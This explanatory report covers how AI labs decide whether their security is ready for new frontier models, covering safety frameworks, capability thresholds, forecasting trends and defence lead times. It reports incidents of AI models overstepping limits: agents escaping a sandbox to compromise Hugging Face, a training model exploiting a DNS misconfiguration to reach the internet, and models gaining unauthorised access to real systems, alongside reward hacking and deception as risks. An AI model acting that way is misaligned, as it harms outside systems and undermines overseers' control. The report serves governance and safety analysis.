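# How AI labs judge whether their security is ready for a new model, and why capability can outrun it

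## What has to be ready, and at which stage of a model's development

AI labs are the companies that build frontier models, which are among the most capable general-purpose models of their day. For each new model, they have to judge whether they can stop others from stealing it, stop people from using it for serious harm, keep it from acting outside its limits, and halt an incident already under way. They make part of this judgement before training begins, part during training, and part shortly before release.

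Since 2023, AI labs have been publishing policies on which capabilities require which protections. These policies are generally called frontier safety frameworks, though individual labs use names such as responsible scaling policy or preparedness framework. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, proposed the idea, and twelve companies had published such a policy by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Most of what the policies contain is voluntary, but California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and sets fines of up to $1 million for violating it. Stelling, Murray and colleagues point out in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) that what counts as a violation remains legally unclear.

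The main problem is that a model may gain a dangerous ability before the defences against that ability work. The period in between is a readiness gap. How much harm the gap can cause depends heavily on the model's stage of development.

### The stages of development

Development starts with pretraining, in which an algorithm adjusts a very large set of numbers, called weights, using an enormous quantity of text and other data, until the model is good at predicting what comes next. Most of the lab's spending on computing goes into producing these weights. They fit into ordinary computer files, so anyone who copies the files has the model.

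The next stage is reinforcement learning. The lab sets the model tasks, such as repairing a program or finding a flaw in software, and rewards success, which shifts the weights towards whatever earned the reward. Many of these tasks need tools. The model writes code and runs it on real machines, and if the lab has set those machines up incorrectly, the model may be able to escape them. Reward hacking is a subtler problem, in which a model collects the reward without doing what the lab intended. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) lists reward hacking, deception and unauthorised access as behaviours that become more serious as models learn to carry out cyberattacks.

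Evaluation, or testing what a model can do, happens both during and after training. It can be dangerous in itself, because to measure hacking ability a lab has to give the model hacking tasks, usually with its refusals switched off. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running through one such test, ExploitGym, broke out of their sandbox (an isolated computing environment meant to keep a model's actions from reaching other systems) and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

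The lab's own staff then begin to use the model for practical work. This internal deployment often precedes any public release. A model in internal use can have access to the wider internet and to the company's Slack messages, code and internal infrastructure, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家. Release, or external deployment, comes last. It exposes the model to far more people, some of whom will try to misuse it.

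OpenAI divides a model's development into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and it has tightened its requirements for each stage since the Hugging Face incident. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review that a model must pass to move from one stage to the next. During training, the lab cannot yet rely on the model to behave as intended, so it depends on isolation and monitoring. OpenAI now trains its frontier models with no live internet access. Later, the model needs more access to be useful. A coding assistant, for example, is of little use without access to the company's code. As the model gains access, the lab has to depend more on the model's behaviour and on controls in the surrounding system.

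### Theft, misuse and unauthorised action

A model's weights can be stolen as soon as they are worth having. A thief can run the model on other hardware, where the lab's monitoring and account bans don't apply, and can retrain it to stop refusing requests. The lab cannot take back a stolen copy. The release date therefore matters little for this risk, and protection that is ready only at launch may be months late.

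Misuse depends on access. Members of the public mostly get theirs at release, but employees and contractors have it earlier, often through internal tools with fewer restrictions than the public product. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company takes this quite far. For models that could automate AI research, it recommends that developers restrict the ability of all insiders, including the chief executive, to get around the rules on use. (This is a recommendation to the whole industry, which Anthropic does not promise to meet on its own.)

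A model can take unauthorised actions even when no one has stolen it and no user is malicious. On September 20, 2026, a research model in training at OpenAI exploited a misconfiguration in DNS, the system that translates internet names into addresses, and reached the live internet from an environment that should have had no connection to it. Such an event can happen without malice on the model's part, because a system rewarded for finishing tasks can find a way to finish them that happens to cross a security boundary.

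The dangers do not all need the same defences. A sandbox can contain a model during training and screening can keep out malicious customers, but neither can replace the other. When OpenAI prepared its model Astra for release, it considered two routes to severe cyber harm: malicious people using the model, and the model taking unauthorised actions. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) notes that the second danger applies during internal development as much as after release.

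### How a threshold works

In its framework, a lab names a capability in advance, describes the level at which it becomes dangerous (the capability threshold), and commits to having certain protections in place once a model reaches that level. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is a good example because an OpenAI model has since crossed the higher of the framework's two thresholds.

OpenAI tracks three kinds of capability under the framework: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A model reaches the High threshold if it significantly increases existing routes to severe harm, and the Critical threshold if it opens a new route with no ready precedent.

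For cybersecurity, a model is High if it removes the bottlenecks that now limit the scale of cyberattacks. It might do so by automating whole operations against reasonably well-protected targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that attackers could really use. A model is Critical if it meets either of these conditions:

- Equipped with tools, and with no human involved, it can find zero-days of every level of severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems and build working exploits for them. A zero-day is a software flaw unknown to the software's maintainers, for which no fix exists yet.
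- Given only a high-level goal, it can devise a novel strategy for attacking hardened targets and carry the attack out from start to finish.

A High model makes familiar attacks cheaper and more frequent, while a Critical model can break into well-secured systems through vulnerabilities their owners didn't know about.

OpenAI requires a High model to have sufficient safeguards before deployment and security controls while it is still in development. If the High rating is for cybersecurity, OpenAI also requires safeguards against a misaligned model, meaning one that acts against its developers' intentions, before any large-scale internal deployment. A Critical model must also have safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it.

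The case for the earlier deadline is strong in cybersecurity, since a model that can break into hardened systems could do so from the cluster where the lab trains it. The lab's own defences are also software, so the model could target them too. OpenAI warned in the framework that an autonomous model able to bypass its sandboxes and monitoring could undermine the company's ability to track every other risk.

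OpenAI's framework lists encryption, strict limits on who has access, independent audits and staff on call around the clock as controls for High models, but it lists none for Critical models. It instead requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified what would meet a Critical standard. This was a reasonable placeholder in April 2025, because OpenAI had no Critical model and expected to update the framework before it had one.

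OpenAI deployed the first model that it treated as High in cybersecurity in February 2026. About six months later, on August 7, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. On August 18 it was still planning the revision of its framework. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) records that the company concluded on September 1 that Astra was Critical and released it two days later. OpenAI had imposed stricter controls in the meantime and paused the Astra work that did not meet them. But there was a clear readiness gap, because it was working out its requirements for a Critical model when it already had the model.

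OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains that the company has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule out that they had, even without direct evidence. This helped with Astra, because the stricter controls started 25 days earlier than they would have if the company had waited for the final verdict.

OpenAI has since moved towards a check that applies whether or not a model has reached a threshold. In late September, it argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that labs should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this would amount to a safety case, the kind of evidence-based argument about risk used in aviation and nuclear power. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning and leave out internal and external deployment, according to The Indian Express' *How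 OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

### What the other labs require, and who decides

Most of the large labs have a version of the same arrangement, but they differ on whether a shortfall in protection would stop them from training further. Of the twelve policies METR compared, nine contained conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development. These policies also change often. METR used version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, and Anthropic has since issued five more versions, the latest in July 2026. The entries below for Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI are based on METR's comparison and are current as of December 2025.

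| Lab | Before release | Before further training |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (April 2025) | Sufficient safeguards for any model at High or above | Security controls at High; sufficient safeguards at Critical, with a halt until OpenAI has specified the standard |
| Anthropic (July 2026) | Continued protections against chemical and biological misuse; a published risk analysis when it deploys a significantly more capable model | No general halt; a delay in two situations that depend on competitors |
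| Google DeepMind (December 2025) | Conditions for halting deployment | Conditions for halting development |
| Meta (December 2025) | Conditions for halting deployment | A stop to development if a model reaches critical risk that Meta cannot mitigate |
| xAI (December 2025) | Conditions for halting deployment | None in METR's comparison |

Anthropic's approach differs from the other labs'. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes how, until February 2026, the company had committed to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place. Anthropic now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and commits only to its own plans. It will delay a model if it has a clear lead over its competitors, or if all of them have strong safety measures that it has yet to match. Both commitments apply only to models that can automate AI research or speed it up dramatically.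 In other cases, Anthropic commits to "strongly consider" a pause.

Anthropic's remaining firm commitments are mainly to analyse and disclose risks. It publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, plus a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. If it concludes that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks than earlier ones, it has 30 days to publish an analysis, so staff may be using the model for weeks before the analysis appears. Anthropic's four thresholds cover known types of chemical and biological weapons, novel types of these weapons, sabotage by misaligned AI, and automated research. It has no separate threshold for cyberattacks, the area in which OpenAI found its first Critical model.

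The other three labs set their thresholds differently. Google DeepMind defines Critical Capability Levels for misuse, machine learning research and misalignment. Meta asks whether a model would uniquely enable one of a set of catastrophic scenarios, and considers only cybersecurity, chemical and biological risks. xAI relies more than most on numerical benchmarks, but says only that it "may utilize" them as thresholds, which leaves it considerable discretion.

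At both OpenAI and Anthropic, a chief executive with a product to ship has a large part in judging whether the protections are good enough. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group, whose members the company's leadership appoints, reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, then decides, and can do so without the group. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and require reports from the leadership, and the board can reverse a decision. At Anthropic, the chief executive decides together with the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy. The two then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body with a say in who sits on the board. The board and the trust have to give explicit approval only when the case for going ahead rests largely on the argument that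 other developers' models pose much of the risk anyway.

Outsiders have less information about Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Stelling and colleagues scored all twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and found that most left it unclear who holds the final decision or a veto. Of the five labs compared here, only Anthropic described a dedicated executive risk officer. The median overall score was 18%, and Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, with an earlier version of its policy. The scores measure written commitments, and a lab may do better or worse in practice. Still, many frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" for steps as large as pausing development, so outsiders cannot predict much about what a lab would do.

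### Capability, defences and response

Under any of these policies, the decision to go ahead depends on three separate questions: what the model can do, whether the defences work, and whether the lab could respond if they failed. A lab can easily treat a good answer to one as an answer to the others.

OpenAI's procedure assesses capability and safeguards in separate reports. The Capabilities Report describes what the model can do, based on a version that almost never refuses, because the aim is to find out what a determined attacker could get from it. The Safeguards Report lists the ways severe harm could occur, the protection against each, the evidence that the protection works, and the remaining risk. OpenAI used to check safeguards by rerunning the capability tests on the protected model, but it now calls that approach flawed. A low score would show that the model refused the requests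 as the testers phrased them, which is weak evidence that it would refuse an attacker who has a month to look for better phrasing.

Incident response gets less attention. OpenAI has a response plan that covers detecting an incident, judging its severity, containing it and reporting it to the authorities. But in the 2025 revision of its Preparedness Framework, it gave safety drills a lower priority in favour of continuous red-teaming, in which testers play the attacker. Red-teaming is a good way to test whether a barrier holds, but it is less clear that it tests whether the right people will stop a training run at three in the morning because of an alert that may be false. By August 2026 OpenAI had a rule that staff should pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is a false alarm.

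The September DNS incident shows how much the answers can differ. The model was able to find the hole and the network isolation failed, but the response worked. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, OpenAI's monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, while the run was still going. If OpenAI had relied on the isolation alone, the model could have stayed connected for much longer before anyone noticed.

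## Before training: forecasting capability and scheduling the defences

A lab commits much of the money for a model before the model exists. It reserves computing hardware, chooses training data and sets a start date. Some defences take many months to build, so they need a schedule too. To set it, the lab has to forecast what the model will be able to do and when. The lab can forecast the model's general ability fairly well, but predicting whether the model could break into a hardened server is much harder.

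### Why general ability is easier to forecast than a dangerous skill

During pretraining, the lab can score a model on how well it predicts the next piece of text. A common score is perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely continuations the model is choosing between, so lower is better. Because the score averages over many predictions, the model's quirks in particular subjects mostly cancel out. Perplexity also tends to fall smoothly as the lab adds data and computing power, so the lab can train a few small models, draw a curve through their scores, and extend it to the large model it is planning. *AI #197*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that OpenAI recently shared the perplexity of its base models over time and suggested using it to track progress.

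But the danger comes from a model's skills rather than its low perplexity. Dangerous skills usually take many steps, and the success rate for the whole chain can change much faster than the success rate for each step. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, uses a simulated attack on a corporate network that has 32 steps. A model that had to get every step right would complete the attack about 3% of the time if it were 90% reliable at each step, and about 52% of the time if it were 98% reliable. A real attacker can retry a failed step or find a way round it, so overall success would rise less steeply. Still, a modest and predictable gain in average reliability can take a model from rarely completing an attack to completing it about half the time.

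A model's capability also depends heavily on what happens after pretraining. Reinforcement learning improves some skills far more than others, depending on which tasks the lab rewards. The software around the model can add capability by letting it use tools and break a problem into parts. *Frontier AI Trends Report* (D'Cruz, Pearson and colleagues, 2025), AISI's first public analysis of trends in its test results, found that in late 2024 the best such software raised success rates on a software engineering benchmark by almost 40%. Whoever runs the model can also spend more on computing power for each attempt. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026, and found that performance kept rising with the computing power used per attempt, with no plateau. An attacker with a large budget may therefore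 get more out of a model than the lab saw in a cheap test.

A lab also can't extrapolate progress in a skill it never thought to measure. Writing about recent advances in cryptography, thezvi warned that AI will gain abilities nobody was considering in advance. Forecasts are limited even for hacking, which AISI does measure. Its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports a clear trend but adds that the evidence cannot show when AI will reach any particular threshold.

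### How fast the trends are moving

The best-known trend is in the length of tasks that models can complete. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then has each model attempt the same tasks and fits a curve for the model's chance of success at each task length. The model's time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a model with a two-hour horizon has about an even chance at a task that would take a person new to the project two hours. The horizon is often misread as the time the model spends working on its own, but when a model succeeds it is usually several times faster than the person.

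METR estimated in 2025 that AI models' time horizons had doubled every seven months since 2019, and possibly every four months in 2024 (*How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, 2025). *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months by November 2026. Public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's newer and harder tasks.

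METR needed longer tasks because measurements above 16 hours were unreliable on the old ones. Individual measurements can be very noisy. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives a plausible range of 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. That is a factor of 13, or nearly four doublings, which is more than a year of progress at the current pace. A lab can therefore be wrong by a year about its model's current capability, even before it forecasts anything.

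The trend also mainly covers work that a computer can check. In the November update, METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning works best where the lab can reward success automatically, as in coding and mathematics. Unfortunately, a computer can often check whether an exploit got into a system too, so hacking skill probably follows the faster trend.

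Epoch AI, a research organisation, measures capability more broadly by combining many benchmarks into a single index. The best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. Models without this ability improved by only 6 points a year. In a related analysis, Epoch AI estimated that progress sped up in April 2024, from about 8 points a year to about 15. Someone extending the earlier trend in early 2024 would have expected roughly half the progress that followed. The speed-up may not be general, though, because Epoch AI found it mainly in programming and mathematics.

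The index and the task-length trend roughly agree. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites a rule of thumb that about five index points correspond to one doubling of the time horizon at 80% success. Fourteen points a year would then mean a doubling every 4.3 months. Their agreement is weak confirmation, because the rule comes from the same models that METR tested.

AISI measures hacking directly, using tasks that require a model to find and exploit weaknesses in a target system. It estimates how long each task would take a human expert. D'Cruz and colleagues reported in December 2025 that the length of the tasks models could complete had grown from under 10 minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025, doubling at least about every eight months. In February 2026, AISI cut its estimate of the doubling time to 4.7 months. Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then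 substantially beat that trend too, and AISI could not tell whether their results were a one-off or the start of a faster trend.

AISI's data have limits. Only six of the tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, so the test could no longer measure how good the model was. AISI also caps the text a model can process per task at 2.5 million tokens (short pieces of text), which keeps results comparable over time but understates what models can do. When it removed the cap, success rates were too high to calculate a time horizon. AISI's larger simulated attacks, by contrast, may overstate what models can do against real targets, because they use small, undefended networks and start with the attacker already inside.

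The 4.7-month figure doesn't depend on one unusual model, because the estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when AISI left out any single model. The safety research firm Lyptus Research tested models with the help of ten security professionals and found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

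OpenAI's models improved particularly fast on its own capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must break into a deliberately vulnerable system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 27% in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. Part of the jump may come from the choice of models, since the second one specialised in coding. OpenAI responded by planning as though every new model could reach its High threshold for cybersecurity. This was sensible, because OpenAI deployed its first High model only about two months later.

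### Whether the trend itself is speeding up

A lab that uses AI to build AI may improve its models faster than the public record suggests. From August to October 2026, four METR researchers examined internal data at Anthropic. They concluded that the company was improving its models at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR thought the speed-up could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed about 80% of it to the use of AI. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, though it had little confidence in that conclusion.

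Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the material could speed up other developers. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that some critics doubt METR can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs.

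Researchers also disagree about what caused the speed-up. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain it. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whose analysis Naam summarises, found that faster growth in spending and other inputs could explain much of it. The cause matters for planning because, if it is spending, progress should slow when budgets stop growing so quickly. If AI is speeding up its own development, each better model may shorten the wait for the next, and a doubling time measured last year will be too long.

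### How long the defences take

Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* gives target dates for some of the company's largest safety projects, and its *Previous goals* page archives the superseded versions. Together, they give a dated record of how long a lab's defences take to build.

One of these projects is an isolated research environment, intended to find out what Anthropic's main work would look like under extreme security, with networks cut off from the outside, a few narrow channels for remote access, and similarly strict physical controls. On April 2, 2026, Anthropic set a target of May 15 for the first phase, which covered only an inventory of the components needed and a preliminary estimate of costs and timelines.

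On May 5, Anthropic moved the date to September 30 to free staff for a broader effort to harden its systems. It also wrote that, after early discussions, it doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, when it thought powerful AI might arrive. On October 19, it judged that it had "broadly achieved" the goal. It had built prototype environments, run work in them to measure the loss of productivity, and begun to put some of the necessary controls into production. But it had not focused on the matching physical controls, again because it prioritised other work.

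A first phase that Anthropic expected to take six weeks took almost six months, and the company still doesn't have a working isolated environment for its research. Most of the delay came from a choice about priorities, and the project might have gone much faster with more people. But security projects usually compete for the same engineers, so a realistic lead time has to include the wait for staff.

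| Anthropic's goal | Original target | Outcome or current target |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated research environment, first phase | May 15, 2026 | Moved to September 30; judged broadly achieved on October 19, without matching physical controls |
| Prototype for checking that outputs come from a specific set of weights | September 30, 2026 | Judged achieved in full |
| Automated search for ways round the chemical and biological weapons filters | January 1, 2027 | Completed October 6, 2026 |
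| Central records of critical AI development work, with AI reviewing them | January 1, 2027 | Target unchanged |
| Broad hardening of internal systems | July 1, 2027 | Target unchanged; datacentre and platform security added in October 2026 |

Some defences arrive early. Anthropic's automated search for ways round its filters was nearly three months ahead of schedule. In all 24 comparisons, the system matched or beat the best submission from outside participants whom Anthropic had offered rewards for the same work. It took one to two days, while the human effort had taken weeks to months. AI can evidently shorten the lead time for defences that depend on searching and testing, but it is less clear that it can do the same for locks, guards and new buildings.

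The last row of the table is the most worrying. Anthropic considers it plausible that its systems could automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams as soon as early 2027. Broad hardening isn't on its list of goals it expects to have mostly met by then. Anthropic aims to complete "a strong majority" of its listed hardening improvements by July 1, 2027. If the early date for automated research is right, there will be a readiness gap of several months even if every project finishes on time.

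### Calculating how late a defence will be

If a capability doubles at a steady rate, the time until it reaches a threshold is:

`time to threshold = d × log2(H*/H0)`

Here `d` is the doubling time, `H0` is the present level, and `H*` is the level at which the model becomes dangerous. The logarithm is the number of doublings between the two levels. Subtracting the formula's result from the defence's lead time shows how late the defence will be.

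Suppose models can now complete 10-hour tasks and a lab thinks the danger starts at 40 hours, which is two doublings away. With METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, models will reach that threshold in 7.2 months. If the lab starts a 12-month defence project today, it will finish 4.8 months too late.

The answer depends heavily on the doubling time, as the same example shows with four published estimates:

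| Doubling time | Source of the estimate | Time to threshold | 12-month defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | AISI, hacking tasks, November 2025 | 16 months | 4 months early |
| 7 months | METR, software tasks since 2019 | 14 months | 2 months early |
| 4.7 months | AISI, hacking tasks, February 2026 | 9.4 months | 2.6 months late |
| 3.6 months | METR, mainly software tasks, November 2026 | 7.2 months | 4.8 months late |

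After about three months, AISI revised its estimate from eight months to 4.7 months. A lab that had planned around the first figure and expected four months of slack would instead have been late.

A new model may also land above the trend. If it is one doubling ahead, only one doubling remains, so capability reaches the threshold in 3.6 months and the defence is 8.4 months late. Halving the doubling time would have the same effect in this example.

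The formula can also show when a lab needs to start. A capability that doubles every 3.6 months grows about tenfold during a 12-month project, so the lab has to begin when its models are at a tenth of the dangerous level, or a twentieth to allow for a model that is one doubling above trend. A framework that calls for protections only once a model reaches the threshold is far too late for a defence that takes a year to build, unless the lab is willing to pause until the defence is ready.

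### What task length leaves out

Task length is only a proxy for danger. OpenAI, for example, does not define any of its thresholds in hours. Many long tasks are harmless, and some dangerous ones may take an expert only an afternoon. The choice of `H*` is therefore a judgement, but the forecast date depends on the logarithm of `H*`, so errors in it have a limited effect. If the lab sets `H*` twice as high as it should, the forecast date will be one doubling time, or 3.6 months, too late.

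METR's main time-horizon measure uses a 50% success rate, but an attacker who can try many times may need a much lower one. With a 10% chance per attempt, 20 independent attempts would succeed at least once 88% of the time. Attempts at the same task aren't independent, however. On tasks close to GPT-5's time horizon, METR found that the model always succeeded at about a third of them and always failed at another third, so retrying would help only with the rest.

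Naam's more basic objection is that benchmark tasks are much tidier than real work. Naam estimates from data that OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's use of AI that models are 80% reliable only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The benchmark trend would predict tasks 33 and 41 times as long. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents' estimated success on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. Success varied with the type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models.

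If Naam is right, the present level in the formula is much too high. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, which would add 18 months at the current pace and make the 12-month project in the example comfortably early. Naam also argues that real-world ability is growing more slowly than the benchmarks. But the objection is stronger for research than for hacking, because research tasks are often ambiguous and it can take weeks to learn whether an idea was any good. A hacker usually has a clear goal and quickly finds out whether an attempt worked.

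### What else widens the gap

A lab can't keep hacking skill down just by leaving hacking out of its training. Meserole (2026), in *The AI Security Landscape*, told a US House subcommittee that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 did extraordinarily well on hacking tasks even though both are general-purpose models. A model that is good at repairing software has to understand how software fails, and an attacker needs the same understanding. OpenAI also notes that attack and defence often rely on the same knowledge. When scheduling its defences, a lab planning a large training run in coding should therefore expect the model to get better at hacking too, even if the lab didn't intend it.

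Meanwhile, the lab's own use of AI agents gives attackers more to target. An agent needs access to code, data and computing clusters to do useful work. Anyone who hijacks the agent gets that access too, and a misbehaving agent already has it. The use of agents inside labs is growing fast. According to OpenAI, its median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices in October 2026, up 62% from September. For researchers at the 90th percentile, the figure was $23,000, more than double the month before. Spending is only a rough guide to how exposed a company is, but no security team can grow by 62% a month.

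### Anthropic's security effort of April 2026

In early April 2026, Anthropic's security team concluded that the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) gives three reasons. Mythos was capable enough to be a target for well-resourced attackers. Anthropic's staff were using autonomous agents on a scale that traditional access controls and monitoring weren't built for. The company was adding infrastructure so quickly that a security operation of fixed capacity would fall behind.

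None of these reasons is a capability threshold, and the security team acted on its own initiative. It directed a company-wide effort whose only goal was to harden the defences. The effort took priority over other work, including research, where necessary.

Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers temporarily moved from pretraining and reinforcement learning to safeguards and security. The product teams paused most new features. Each team had to meet strict exit criteria before its members could return to their previous work. Most teams had met theirs by early summer, so the main part of the effort took roughly two to three months.

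Much of the work was fairly ordinary security engineering. Anthropic reduced the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to systems that held model weights or customer data. It set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default, which makes it harder for an attacker to send out stolen weights or for a model to reach the internet. It also required internal services to verify each other's identity, retired old configurations and shared services, strengthened the isolation of its workloads, and improved its visibility into activity on individual machines.

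Few of these measures are specific to AI, and Anthropic could have taken many of them before it had Mythos Preview. The model was already in reinforcement learning in February, about two months before the effort began. The company could do this much work in a few months because it was willing to halt most product development. A lab that isn't willing to do that should allow more lead time.

It is hard to tell how much of the gap Anthropic closed, because its account gives neither the exit criteria nor any measure of exposure before and after the effort. Anthropic acknowledges that the effort also had a significant blind spot around evaluations, especially those run by outside organisations. In July, the company reported three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems after an outside evaluator's test environment was mistakenly left connected to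 the internet. Anthropic believes that its internal security did not contribute to these incidents. But the April effort had concentrated on systems that Anthropic ran, and its exposure also included systems run by others.

In May, Anthropic also postponed a longer-term defence, the isolated research environment, to speed up the broad hardening. This was probably the right choice, since basic controls protect the models that already exist. But a lab that is behind on this year's defences will tend to take people from work on next year's, and may then fall behind on those as well.

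### Whether steady progress would solve the problem

In June 2026, Chris Meserole argued that the hacking ability of the latest models was not a sudden jump and should not have surprised anyone. Meserole heads the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The main evidence is a forecast from early 2025, in which Govind Pimpale and colleagues predicted that scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software engineering, would rise from about 60% to 87% by early 2026. The leading models scored around 80% at the start of 2026, and Mythos Preview later scored 93%.

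Meserole also points to flaws that AI has found in real software. In 2024, an AI agent found and patched a flaw in the widely used database SQLite during a US government competition. In 2025, researchers at UC Berkeley used AI to find 15 zero-days, and Google's Big Sleep agent found about 20 more.

This is good evidence that the general direction was visible, but weaker evidence that there was no jump. A percentage score flattens out near the top, so a large improvement can look small. The forecast would have left 13% of the SWE-bench tasks unsolved, and Mythos Preview left only 7%. SWE-bench also measures coding, whereas AISI measured hacking and found that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were both well above trend. The counts of flaws come from different teams with different budgets, so it is hard to fit a trend to them.

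Even if Meserole is right and progress is completely steady, a defence can be late. The worked example assumed steady progress, and its defence was 4.8 months late because it took 12 months and the lab started 7.2 months before the threshold. Steady progress makes the date of a threshold easier to predict, but that helps only if the lab acts on the prediction early enough.

OpenAI, for example, correctly forecast in December 2025 that the rapid rise in hacking ability would continue, and it prepared for every new model to be High. Eight months later, it could not rule out that Astra had reached the next threshold, Critical, and it had yet to specify the controls for a Critical model. If anything, Meserole's argument makes the labs look worse, because the trend had been visible for nearly two years and they could have used that time to prepare.

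A lab might still wait because forecasts have often been wrong, and because strict security slows researchers down from the first day, while the danger it guards against may be years away. Anthropic is now considering the opposite approach of slowing model development. It plans to publish policy options for controlling the pace of AI development by January 15, 2027, or explain why it decided not to.

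The problem is worst for the defences that take longest to build. In May, Anthropic doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. A capability that doubles every 3.6 months grows about a hundredfold in two years. If an isolated network took two years to build, a lab that needed one would have to start when its models were at about a hundredth of the dangerous level, with very little evidence to justify the expense.

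## After training: testing what the model can do

A lab can forecast roughly when to expect a dangerous ability, but it has to test the trained model to find out whether the model has it. OpenAI and Anthropic have used much the same procedure. They choose a version of the model, stop it from refusing, get the best performance they can out of it, and run automated tests. Experts may then try the model on realistic targets, and the lab compares the results with its threshold. One successful attack is enough to prove that the model can carry it out, but even many failures don't prove that it can't, because the testers may have gone about it badly.

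### Which version to test, and how often

During training, the lab regularly saves copies of the model, called checkpoints. An early checkpoint may lack abilities that later training adds, but if the lab waits to test the last one, its staff may already have been using a dangerous model for weeks.

OpenAI tests every frontier model it plans to release, and any agent that substantially advances the frontier, even if only staff will use it. It retests a model when the conditions of use change, for instance when customers are first allowed to retrain the model. If OpenAI's forecasts suggest that a model could be dangerous before release, it picks a checkpoint to test during development. Its framework doesn't specify how much training should come before that checkpoint, so OpenAI has to judge the timing.

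Anthropic used to follow a more mechanical rule. It ran its full set of tests when a model had four times the effective compute of the last fully tested model, or when six months of improvements in fine-tuning and prompting had accumulated. Effective compute counts better algorithms as well as more hardware, so a fourfold increase means the model has improved as much as if the lab had trained the old one with four times the computing power. Anthropic added the six-month limit because it had no way to convert improvements made after pretraining into effective compute.

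Anthropic's current policy uses a ninefold yearly increase in effective compute as an example of normal progress. At that pace, a fourfold increase takes `12 × ln 4 / ln 9`, or about 7.6 months, so the six-month limit would come first. If progress doubled in Anthropic's sense, to 81-fold a year, the compute trigger would come every 3.8 months. Such a rule is attractive because testing automatically becomes more frequent as progress speeds up.

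The time limit was originally three months, but Anthropic found that this pushed its teams to run tests often instead of improving them. Anthropic extended the limit to six months in October 2024 and dropped the compute trigger in February 2026. It now relies on its regular Risk Reports and on its own judgement of when a new model needs a separate analysis. This is more flexible, but no numerical threshold now requires a full round of tests between reports.

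### Stopping the model from refusing

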